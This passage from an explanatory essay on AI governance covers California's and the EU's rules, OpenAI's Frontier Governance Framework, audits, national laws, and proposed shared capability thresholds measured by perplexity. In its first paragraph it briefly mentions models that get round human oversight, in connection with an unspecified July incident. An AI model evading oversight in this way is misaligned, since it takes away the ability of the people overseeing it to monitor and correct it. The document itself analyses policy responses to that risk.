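Laws can make some of these duties compulsory. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union has a code of practice for the most capable models. In May, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it complies with both. The framework covers models that the company has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases involving models that get round human oversight. A law with the same limits could leave out much of what went wrong in July.

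A law that requires a company to follow its own framework gives it more reason to keep its promises, but still lets it decide what to promise. An audit law would also have an independent examiner check the company's tests and safeguards. But if the examiner judges them against the company's own threshold, the audit cannot show that the threshold is in the right place. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory national rules based on what models can do, and will support state laws until then. Rules that apply to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious, though they may hurt smaller companies more.

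Audits and national laws do not address a race between countries, so some developers now propose coordinating the pace of development. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* describes OpenAI's call for international standards on what counts as good evidence and how rigorous safeguards should be. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further and proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to InfoCom, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before a model crossed each shared threshold, and could raise the limits as safety methods improved.

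OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely pieces. The score depends on how a company divides up the text, so if a second company used pieces half as long, an equally good model would score about 2.8, the square root of 8. Companies could correct for this by measuring the same text in the same units, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

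Shared thresholds would address competition more directly than outside evaluators can, since a company that stopped would know that its rivals had to stop at the same point. But shared thresholds would need evaluators to measure every company's models the same way, and governments to act against any company that went ahead anyway. OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.
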